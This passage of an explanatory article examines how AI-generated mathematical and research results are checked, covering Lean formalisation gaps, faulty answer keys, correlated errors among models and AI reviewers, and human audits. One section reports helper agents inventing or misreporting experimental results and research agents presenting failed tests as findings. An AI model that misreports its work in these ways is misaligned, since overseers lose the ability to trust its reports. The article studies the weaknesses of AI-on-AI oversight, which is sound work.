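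An earlier test gives some idea of how often unformalised proofs fail. In February 2026 OpenAI tried all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that specialists had set from their own research. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish in such fields without expert review. After experts commented, the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. One attempt that it had been confident about was wrong. The October model is newer and probably better, so its error rate may be much lower.

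### Why the failed attempts matter

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot estimate how many of the published proofs are likely to be wrong.

Suppose the model correctly solves 300 of the 4,000 problems and writes a wrong but convincing proof for 2 per cent of the other 3,700. That adds 74 false results, so about one in five of the 374 apparent solutions is wrong. If OpenAI had posed only 1,000 problems and the model had solved the same 300, there would be 14 false results among 314, or fewer than one in 20. The model writes convincing wrong proofs for 2 per cent of the problems it fails to solve in both cases, but the share of published results that are wrong is over four times higher in the first.

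Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement, so if the formal statements are faithful, all 74 false results would have to be among those without a Lean proof. With 42 per cent of the 374 results formalised, about 217 are not, and a third of those would be wrong. These figures are invented, and the true ones may be far better, but they show why the accuracy of the formalised results is little guide to the accuracy of the rest.

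### A paper and its Lean code that do not match

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes of a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the company's 166-page paper argues that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI also published Lean code, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

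Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the code proves different intermediate results. One of them, Lemma 8.6, concerns an equation whose solution is a function on a doubly periodic plane. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper requires m + 4 derivatives of the given function F, while the Lean code requires m + 5, which makes its lemma weaker.

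The difference comes from how each argument sums an infinite series. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has s well-behaved derivatives, the wave at k has size at most about 1/|k|ˢ, where |k| is the distance of k from zero. Solving the equation can multiply this by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|ᵐ. With s = m + 4 the terms shrink like 1/|k|³, and with s = m + 5 they shrink like 1/|k|⁴.

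About 2πr pairs lie near distance r, so the totals behave like the sum of 1/r² in the paper and of 1/r³ in the code. Both sums are finite, so the paper's stronger claim looks sound at this step. With only m + 3 derivatives, the total would behave like the sum of 1/r, which grows without limit. Lean has checked only the version with five extra derivatives, so anyone using the lemma with four still has to rely on the written argument.

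In a second case, the two bounds are hard to compare because the paper's bound on the effect of pressure uses one quantity, while the Lean code's bound uses that quantity and another.

If the final statement in the code expresses the Navier–Stokes problem correctly, the Lean proof establishes the theorem whatever the paper contains, and Hansen himself thinks the code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. It has confirmed the mismatch between the paper and the code, which the researchers noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Checking the code does not verify a different proof in the paper, just as differencing one of de Prony's two manuscripts would not have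 checked the other.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They classify the task as harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no program can solve in general. Their theorem concerns the worst possible texts, so estimating how often ordinary translations go wrong requires checking samples.

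### How often formal statements are wrong

Even careful people often write a formal statement that differs from the theorem they have in mind. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team formalised 50 statements from the journal by hand and reviewed them. The team then ran AI audits, which found mistakes in 11 of the 50. It confirmed and fixed these before release, and nobody has reported another since.

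The team also cites FormalConjectures, a public collection of formal statements, most of them open problems. By 2 October 2026 it held 3,604 statements and had accepted 511 corrections to wrong ones, about one for every seven statements. Some statements may have needed more than one correction.

AI translations have similar or higher error rates, depending on the test. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports an audit of 59 machine-written statements, of which 53 compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well-formed. Most of the human reviewers judged 47 of these 53 faithful, but one of the 47 later turned out to be unfaithful, so 7 of the statements that compiled were wrong.

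The error that had slipped through concerned an infinite series. The formal version added the assumption that the series still has a finite sum when every minus sign becomes a plus. The series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + … has a finite sum, but 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … does not, so a theorem with the extra assumption would not apply to the first series.

An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof can prove a true statement that has little to do with the problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a problem whose answer is 129, where the formal statement is that some number n greater than 125 equals 129. Lean accepts this, but it would also accept the statement with 130 or any other number above 125. About three-quarters of the 314 proved statements were true and non-trivial, but only about 43 per cent were faithful to the problem.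 That estimate is based on 45 examples and one annotator.

| What people or AI systems formalised | Statements | Wrong | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals* theorems, by hand | 50 | 11 (22%) | AI audits, then the team |
| Machine translations that compiled | 53 | 7 (13%) | Human majority and one later Lean check |
| Machine statements with a Lean proof | 314 | about 57% | One annotator, from 45 examples |
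| Research claims with a successful formalisation | 7 | 3 | One researcher |

The last row comes from *Beyond Correctness* (2026). Its seven cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistakes are typical. One file had "sorry" in its central definition, another proved only one direction of an equivalence, and the third reduced a probability to a trivial case.

Even the lowest rate is far above that of Vlacq's table, where one logarithm in 240 was wrong. If OpenAI's formal statements were wrong as often as the first two rows suggest, between 20 and 34 of its 156 formalised results would not match the claims in the manuscripts. OpenAI may have checked its statements more closely, and many of the mismatches would be small, like the fifth derivative.

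*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test that catches some of these errors without anyone reading the statement. For problems that have a single answer, the method is to formalise each problem twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. If Lean accepts proofs of both, the formal statement cannot be faithful. In the example above, 129 and 130 would both pass. Lean accepted at least one answer for 46 per cent of the statements, and the test flagged 5.4 per cent of all statements, so about one accepted statement in nine was provably wrong.

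The test works like checking a logarithm table with the product rule. It finds inconsistencies within the material, but it misses a wrong statement that still allows only one answer.

Otherwise somebody has to compare the formal statement with the original. *M2F* (2026) describes a system that formalises whole textbooks and papers. Its developers accept only a human audit as proof that a statement is faithful, since AI reviewers might make the same errors as the model that wrote it. The auditor checks the order of "for all" and "there exists", the conditions on each variable, the strength of the conclusion, and any assumption that appears on only one side. The audit of the textbook statements led to no corrections, which is encouraging, but the team that formalised the *Annals* theorems had also finished a human review before the AI audits found 11 mistakes in its work.

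### Answer keys that are wrong

Many tests of AI systems use a simpler check than formal proof. FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses questions with definite answers, often whole numbers, so a program can compare a model's answer with the key. Like checking an entry against an older table, this takes almost no effort per answer, but it is only as reliable as the key.

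Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again and found that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI believed most of these flags were valid but had people check them before changing anything.

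The corrected version appeared on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The hardest problems, those in Tier 4, were faulty slightly less often than the others (19 of 50, compared with 128 of 300), but they were harder to repair. Epoch removed more than a third of the faulty Tier 4 problems and only one in 25 of the faulty problems in the other tiers.

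If the 42 per cent applies to the problems in the earlier sample, the second reviewers noticed only about one faulty problem in eight. The comparison is rough, because Epoch added problems over time and may have counted smaller faults in 2026, but the gap is large. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve and the hardest take days, so reviewers probably read the author's solution instead of working out their own. Proofreaders who compared a page with its copy were similarly likely to miss errors already in the copy.

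A wrong answer key marks right answers as wrong. It can also mark a wrong answer as right if the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the problem. When the key and a model disagree, somebody has to find out which is wrong, as Kulik failed to do with Wolfram's table. The Mathematical Tables Project also started from Wolfram's table, but found its errors by comparing it with newly computed results.

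Published theorems can also be faulty answer keys. In seven of the 50 *Annals* papers, the audits found that an assumption was missing from the printed theorem, which made it false as written. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and a specialist would supply them without noticing, but a program that takes the printed theorem literally would be trying to prove something false.

### Rerunning an analysis and looking up its references

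Most research papers report data, and the nearest equivalent to recomputing a table entry is to rerun the same code on the same data. If the output matches the printed numbers, the paper has no copying errors and its author did not invent results after the calculation. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the method, such as excluding the wrong patients, just as two human computers using the same wrong constant would agree.

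A rerun also requires the data. In April 2026 a psychology journal published a survey of 1,923 adults about how using AI affects confidence at work. Sandra Grinschgl of the University of Bern noticed, without needing the data, that the bars in one chart did not match their labels. The journal retracted the paper after its author, the head of an AI company, refused to share the data with the editors, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

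References are easier to check, because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues examined nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The share of papers citing a work that did not exist rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and about one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest rise came in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread, but the audit counted all papers, not only those written with AI help. It also did not measure how many of the analyses would reproduce. A reference can also exist without supporting the sentence that cites it, and a reader has to check that.

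### Where the comparison with tables fails

Differencing and sums of ten work on a table because its neighbouring entries can be predicted from one another. They have no equivalent for AI-produced manuscripts, since a manuscript on one problem cannot be used to predict the result of the next. The remaining checks examine each result by itself and take the most work.

A research result is usually expected to be new, unlike a table entry such as the logarithm of 52943. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a report on SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. The model had found existing papers that he had missed. A Lean proof of each solution would not have exposed the mistake, because the solutions could all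 have been correct without being new.

The novelty of a later result is less clear. Astra's key step in one proof combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result creative and elementary. Specialists who agree on every line of the proof can still disagree about whether it counts as a breakthrough.

Mathematicians also want to learn from a proof. Those interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct, but James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the paper could help the field after serious rewriting. Sailors did not need to understand how a human computer had worked out the Moon's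 position, but understanding was much of the reason for asking the Navier–Stokes question, since researchers hoped for new tools to study turbulence.

OpenAI has brought in outside specialists to check some results. According to OpenAI, a group of mathematicians checked its model's disproof of a conjecture about points at equal distances and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In late October the company claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computing problems must take. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, are checking the disproof with Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At their request, OpenAI published the text and a Lean version at once, according to Inc. Russia.

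The company took the opposite course with a third result, on the Yang–Mills theory that underlies much of particle physics. It says that its model has proved that the theory has a sound mathematical foundation, but it is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, and until then nobody else can check it.

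## AI systems as checkers of other AI systems' results

Five physicists are deciding what to do with OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, but few of the company's 722 mathematical manuscripts will get that much attention. Another AI model could read them all. Its check would be like a second computation of a table, which helps only if the two human computers make different mistakes. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that two AI models are rarely as independent as people working apart, and are more likely to share errors, like two human computers using the same misprinted book.

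### How often two models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They used recorded answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. On the other, run by the AI platform Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

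Two models that picked wrong options at random would pick the same one 33 per cent of the time on HELM and 13 per cent of the time on Hugging Face. Real pairs of models picked the same wrong option 60 and 42 per cent of the time on average. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since two models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often on HELM.

In the c + p²m model of duplicate computation, m is the chance that two wrong results coincide. For two HELM models, m is 0.6. If each model gets a fifth of the questions wrong, independently of the other, both give the same wrong answer on 0.2² × 0.6, or 2.4 per cent, of the questions. If they chose their wrong answers at random, this would happen on 1.3 per cent.

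Some pairs do far worse because they also fail on the same questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of HELM questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. If each had been wrong on 22 per cent independently and had chosen its wrong answers at random, they would have shared a wrong answer on only 1.6 per cent of questions. The other 20 percentage points count towards c, the share of results that a common cause spoils. A comparer who relied on this pair would miss about 220 errors in 1,000 answers. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, so a comparer would have had no warning.

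Adding more models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but voting did not reliably pick out the correct answer.

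For numerical answers, researchers can measure how closely the errors move together with a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always rise and fall together. If n answers have errors that correlate at r, their average is worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate rough quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models. Thirty answers from different models are therefore worth 1.65 independent ones. Repeated answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, so thirty of them are worth only 1.1. Asking the same model again is close to copying.

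The correlation is higher still for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is loose because those figures come from other research. Forecast errors can also correlate when nobody has made a mistake. If two careful forecasters both give an event a 20 per cent chance and it happens, both are off by the same amount.

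### Whether stronger models share more mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after controlling for which company developed them. Their HELM figures imply that two models of average accuracy choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, and that this rises to 74 per cent when each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average.

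Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure compares their actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (actual − expected) / (1 − expected).

If two models each get 80 per cent of ten-option questions right and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/9, or 64.4 per cent, of the questions. If they actually agree on 75 per cent, their similarity is 0.30. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in the same band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

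Wrong answer keys could account for part of this trend. Where the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and appear to make the same mistake. As models make fewer real mistakes, such cases make up a larger share of their apparent errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* looked for this problem and flagged 5.5 per cent of its questions. Removing them changed the average error per question by only 5.3 per cent, so wrong keys were not the main cause there. They could matter more in harder tests such as FrontierMath, where so many problems needed correcting.

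In a study of programming, by contrast, stronger models shared fewer failures than weaker ones. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. On a scale where 0 means independent failures, one pair that included a strong model scored 0.80, while the most closely matched pair of weak models scored 2.40. Stronger models avoided the simple errors that weaker ones shared. Programs can also go wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer can, which may explain why the result differs from that of multiple-choice tests. However, repeated programs from the same strong model tended to fail on the same tests.

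*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, with a likely range of 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. The shared failure rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was about 2 per cent.

Chen also proves that no set of pairwise correlations can determine how often all the models fail at once. For example, if three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors in every pair are unrelated, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. A developer who measures only pairs may therefore badly misjudge a panel of three or more.

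The 5.2 per cent is an upper limit on undetected errors for this panel, because models that fail on the same problem often give different answers, which a comparer would notice. Some of the 17 failures may come from the answer key or the grading program. Chen had to regrade the answers after finding that an earlier program misread those of models that wrote at length.

### Programs that AI agents wrote separately

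In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, replacing the 27 student programs with programs written by coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. They gave the agents the same missile-interceptor specification and tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

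The 48 programs then ran on a million further tests. Twenty-seven never failed, compared with 6 of the 27 student programs. But two or more failed together on 429 tests, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a threefold improvement, compared with 19-fold for the student programs.

The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 tests. A vote of three would then fail on those tests whenever at least two of the three programs were among the 18, which is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups. The average over all groups would be 5,406 × 419/17,296, or 131 failures. The worst single program failed on 10,469 tests, but no group of three failed on more than 419, so voting removed nearly all the separate mistakes but not the shared one.

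The main mistake the programs shared was geometrical. Under the specification, they had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many measured the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in programs written in different languages.

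The interceptor problem may exaggerate the danger of shared failures. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, pointed out that it combines many conditions with "or". A wrong condition affects the result only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program, so unrelated faults can appear together. The 224 problems of Nogueira and colleagues are a broader test, but voting helped little there either. With five programs, it raised the share of fully correct results from 88 per cent to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independence would have given. With five programs from the same model, that proportion was 24 per cent. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) also found that AI-written variants can make software more reliable but do not eliminate shared failures.

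### Scanning published mathematics for errors

An AI checker can also look for mistakes in finished papers. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, applied a system built with GPT-5 and Claude to tens of thousands of mathematical papers on arXiv, the field's main online archive. In his examples, the system works out its own proof, compares it with the author's, and returns a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct", "paper incomplete" or "both wrong".

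| Field | Papers | Flagged as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and overview | 403 | 55 | 13.6% |
| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 2,347 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 2,271 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 228 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology | 446 | 16 | 3.6% |

The rows of the table add up to 4,917 flags in 48,996 papers, or about one in ten. Rivin gives the total number of papers as over 37,000 in one place and over 65,000 in another. He gives the rate for category theory as 6.1 per cent in the table but 0 per cent elsewhere in the paper.

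The larger problem is that Rivin reports no human check of a sample of the flags and no false-alarm rate. The one in ten is therefore the share of papers the system flagged. The share with real errors could be much lower, or higher if the system missed many errors.

Seven of the flagged papers are by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. In four of them, the verdict was that both Euler and the model were wrong. One of these concerns when an infinite sum of powers of x has a finite expression. The system's counterexample uses the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, and its formula for the sum, (1 + x)/(1 − x³), is correct. But the report also contains the false claim that the gaps between the exponents are unbounded, when they are never larger than 2. The example may still refute Euler's claim despite this error.

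*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate, which the arXiv scan lacks, though for a different system. The paper tested AI graders on 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems. With stricter instructions, the model GPT-OSS-120B missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. Combining several sets of instructions gave a rate of 14 per cent for both kinds of mistake. Even if every paper on arXiv were correct, a checker with that false-alarm rate would produce more flags than Rivin's system did.

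The value of such a checker depends on how many of the results are wrong to begin with. The table applies the two 14 per cent rates to 1,000 results:

| Faulty results | Caught | Missed | Sound results flagged | Share of flags that are right | Errors per 1,000 results that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 137 | 11% | 3 |
| 100 | 86 | 14 | 126 | 41% | 18 |
| 300 | 258 | 42 | 98 | 72% | 65 |

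When errors are rare, most of an AI checker's flags are false alarms, and someone has to check them, as human computers had to check differences that exceeded Comrie's limits by chance. Most flags are correct when errors are common, but more errors also go undetected.

### AI reviews of AI research

Unlike checking a proof, assessing most research requires judgement about what to test and what the results show. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model expects. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, plus processors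 for experiments. A member of each original team then graded the agent's paper on that team's question.

The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them too early, and presented the failures as findings. One agent concluded from a few unsuccessful signals that no usable signal existed. A rerun of that question with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

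The agents also had AI reviewers. One of them saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the flaws that the human graders raised later, but it usually gave a "weak reject" where the humans rejected outright, and it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones. An outside AI review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this too much weight. The agents answered most criticism by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

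Both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment cannot distinguish a good AI reviewer from one that rejects everything. A comparer who marked every entry in a table as wrong would also catch every blunder. The test would need to include some good papers. The experiment is also small, and the graders had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers.

AI checking did work in a narrower task. The researchers found five cases in which helper agents invented or misreported results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check the helpers' work, caught all five before they reached the final paper. It could presumably compare a reported number with the experiment's output, which is more like proofreading against the original than judging an argument.

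A reviewer is less reliable when it relies only on its own knowledge. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51 per cent against 41.

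Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right when they shared them. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. This underrating will matter more as AI systems produce results that their checkers could not have found.

### Planting errors to test the checker

Developers can estimate how many errors a checker misses by inserting known errors into correct results, mixing these altered results with the rest, and counting how many of the planted errors the checker reports. If it finds f of s planted errors and n real ones, the estimated number of real errors is n × s/f. This is Polya's two-reader formula, with the list of planted errors replacing the second reader's list.

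*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a large trial of this kind. In the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws (86 per cent) and 18 previously unknown real ones. The formula gives an estimate of 21 real flaws, so three would remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since the real flaws had already escaped human programmers and may be harder to see than planted ones. With only 63 planted flaws, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 75 to 92 per cent.

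Planted errors can also show whether the checker tends to miss the same errors that the maker, the model that produced the results, tends to make. Ghanem applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to this case: more errors escape than independence predicts when the checker overlooks the cases that the maker gets wrong. Ghanem divides the checker's miss rate on the maker's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. Suppose a model makes errors in 10 per cent of its results and the checker misses 14 per cent of errors that people planted. If the two were independent, 1.4 per cent of all results would contain an undetected error. If a careful audit finds 4 per cent instead, the checker misses 40 per cent of the model's own errors. The ratio is then about 2.9, and the planted errors alone would have greatly overstated the checker's reliability. Ghanem proposes the test but does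 not report results from it for makers and checkers of research.

The ordinary two-reader estimate of remaining errors, without planted errors, will be too low if the readers are two AI models that overlook the same errors. If each model catches 86 of 100 errors, and each also misses half of the errors that the other misses, the formula gives about one remaining error when there are seven.

### Different methods and human audits

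Changing the checking method may help more than changing the model. *Theoria* (2026) compares a system that checks solutions step by step with two AI judges that assess each solution as a whole. Between them, the three made errors on 15 problems. Of the problems that at least one method in a pair got wrong, both got 14 to 36 per cent wrong, depending on the pair. Combining the methods improved the results.

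The paper treats this overlap as low, and it is low compared with that of identical checkers, but it is higher than independence would predict. If the test had 105 problems, as the paper's figures suggest, three independent methods with so few errors would overlap by less than 8 per cent. With 15 problems, one or two coincidences change these percentages a great deal, so the evidence for varying the method is encouraging but thin.

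Bishop describes two programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system that failed together less often than independent programs would. Both had faults in the same function, but one program's fault always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so they were never wrong at the same time. A proof assistant may offer a similar advantage over an AI reader, except where the formal statement misrepresents the problem.

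Only an outside check can show how many errors the maker and the checker share. The most direct check is for people to examine a random sample of the results that passed. If a fraction q of the passed results is wrong, a sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when q = 3/n. A sample of 60 with no errors therefore supports the claim that at most about 5 per cent of the passed results are wrong. Three errors in the sample would suggest an error rate of 5 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 14 per cent.

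Sampling also makes the human work manageable. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed an expert and days of review. At two days per manuscript, one person would need 1,444 working days, or between six and seven years, to read all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts, and 120 days to read a sample of 60.

The audit's reliability depends on how many errors the auditors catch. Epoch AI's second reviewers, for example, seem to have missed most of the faulty FrontierMath problems. Planting errors in the sample they checked would have shown how many they were missing. Auditors should also reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's verdict because, as Ghanem notes, a person who has read it is no longer an independent check.

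### How far to rely on AI review

AI review is more useful for finding errors than for showing that none remain. When it flags an error, it usually points to a particular step, and a specialist can often confirm a sign error or a counterexample quickly. If it reports no errors, the specialist has nothing specific to inspect. False alarms waste time, and they can introduce errors if someone "corrects" a result that was right, as Kulik did with Wolfram's logarithm of the number 1658.

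Human peer review is also far from perfect. Kirgis and colleagues report that NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. The conference does not ask its reviewers to verify every line, so an AI reader that catches most faulty proofs would add a check that many papers never get.

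People may wrongly treat a pass from an AI checker as a substitute for reading the result themselves. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Repeated AI review also changes which errors remain. Bishop describes a project in which several teams wrote programs for a reactor's safety system. Mistakes in the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found in the project, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. The tests removed most of the programmers' own slips but few of the faults that came from the shared specification.

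If a developer has a model revise its papers until an AI reviewer finds no more errors, the remaining errors will similarly be those the reviewer cannot detect. Another check by the same reviewer would find few of them, however many there were. The final check should therefore come from a proof assistant, where one can be used, or from people who have not seen the earlier reviews.
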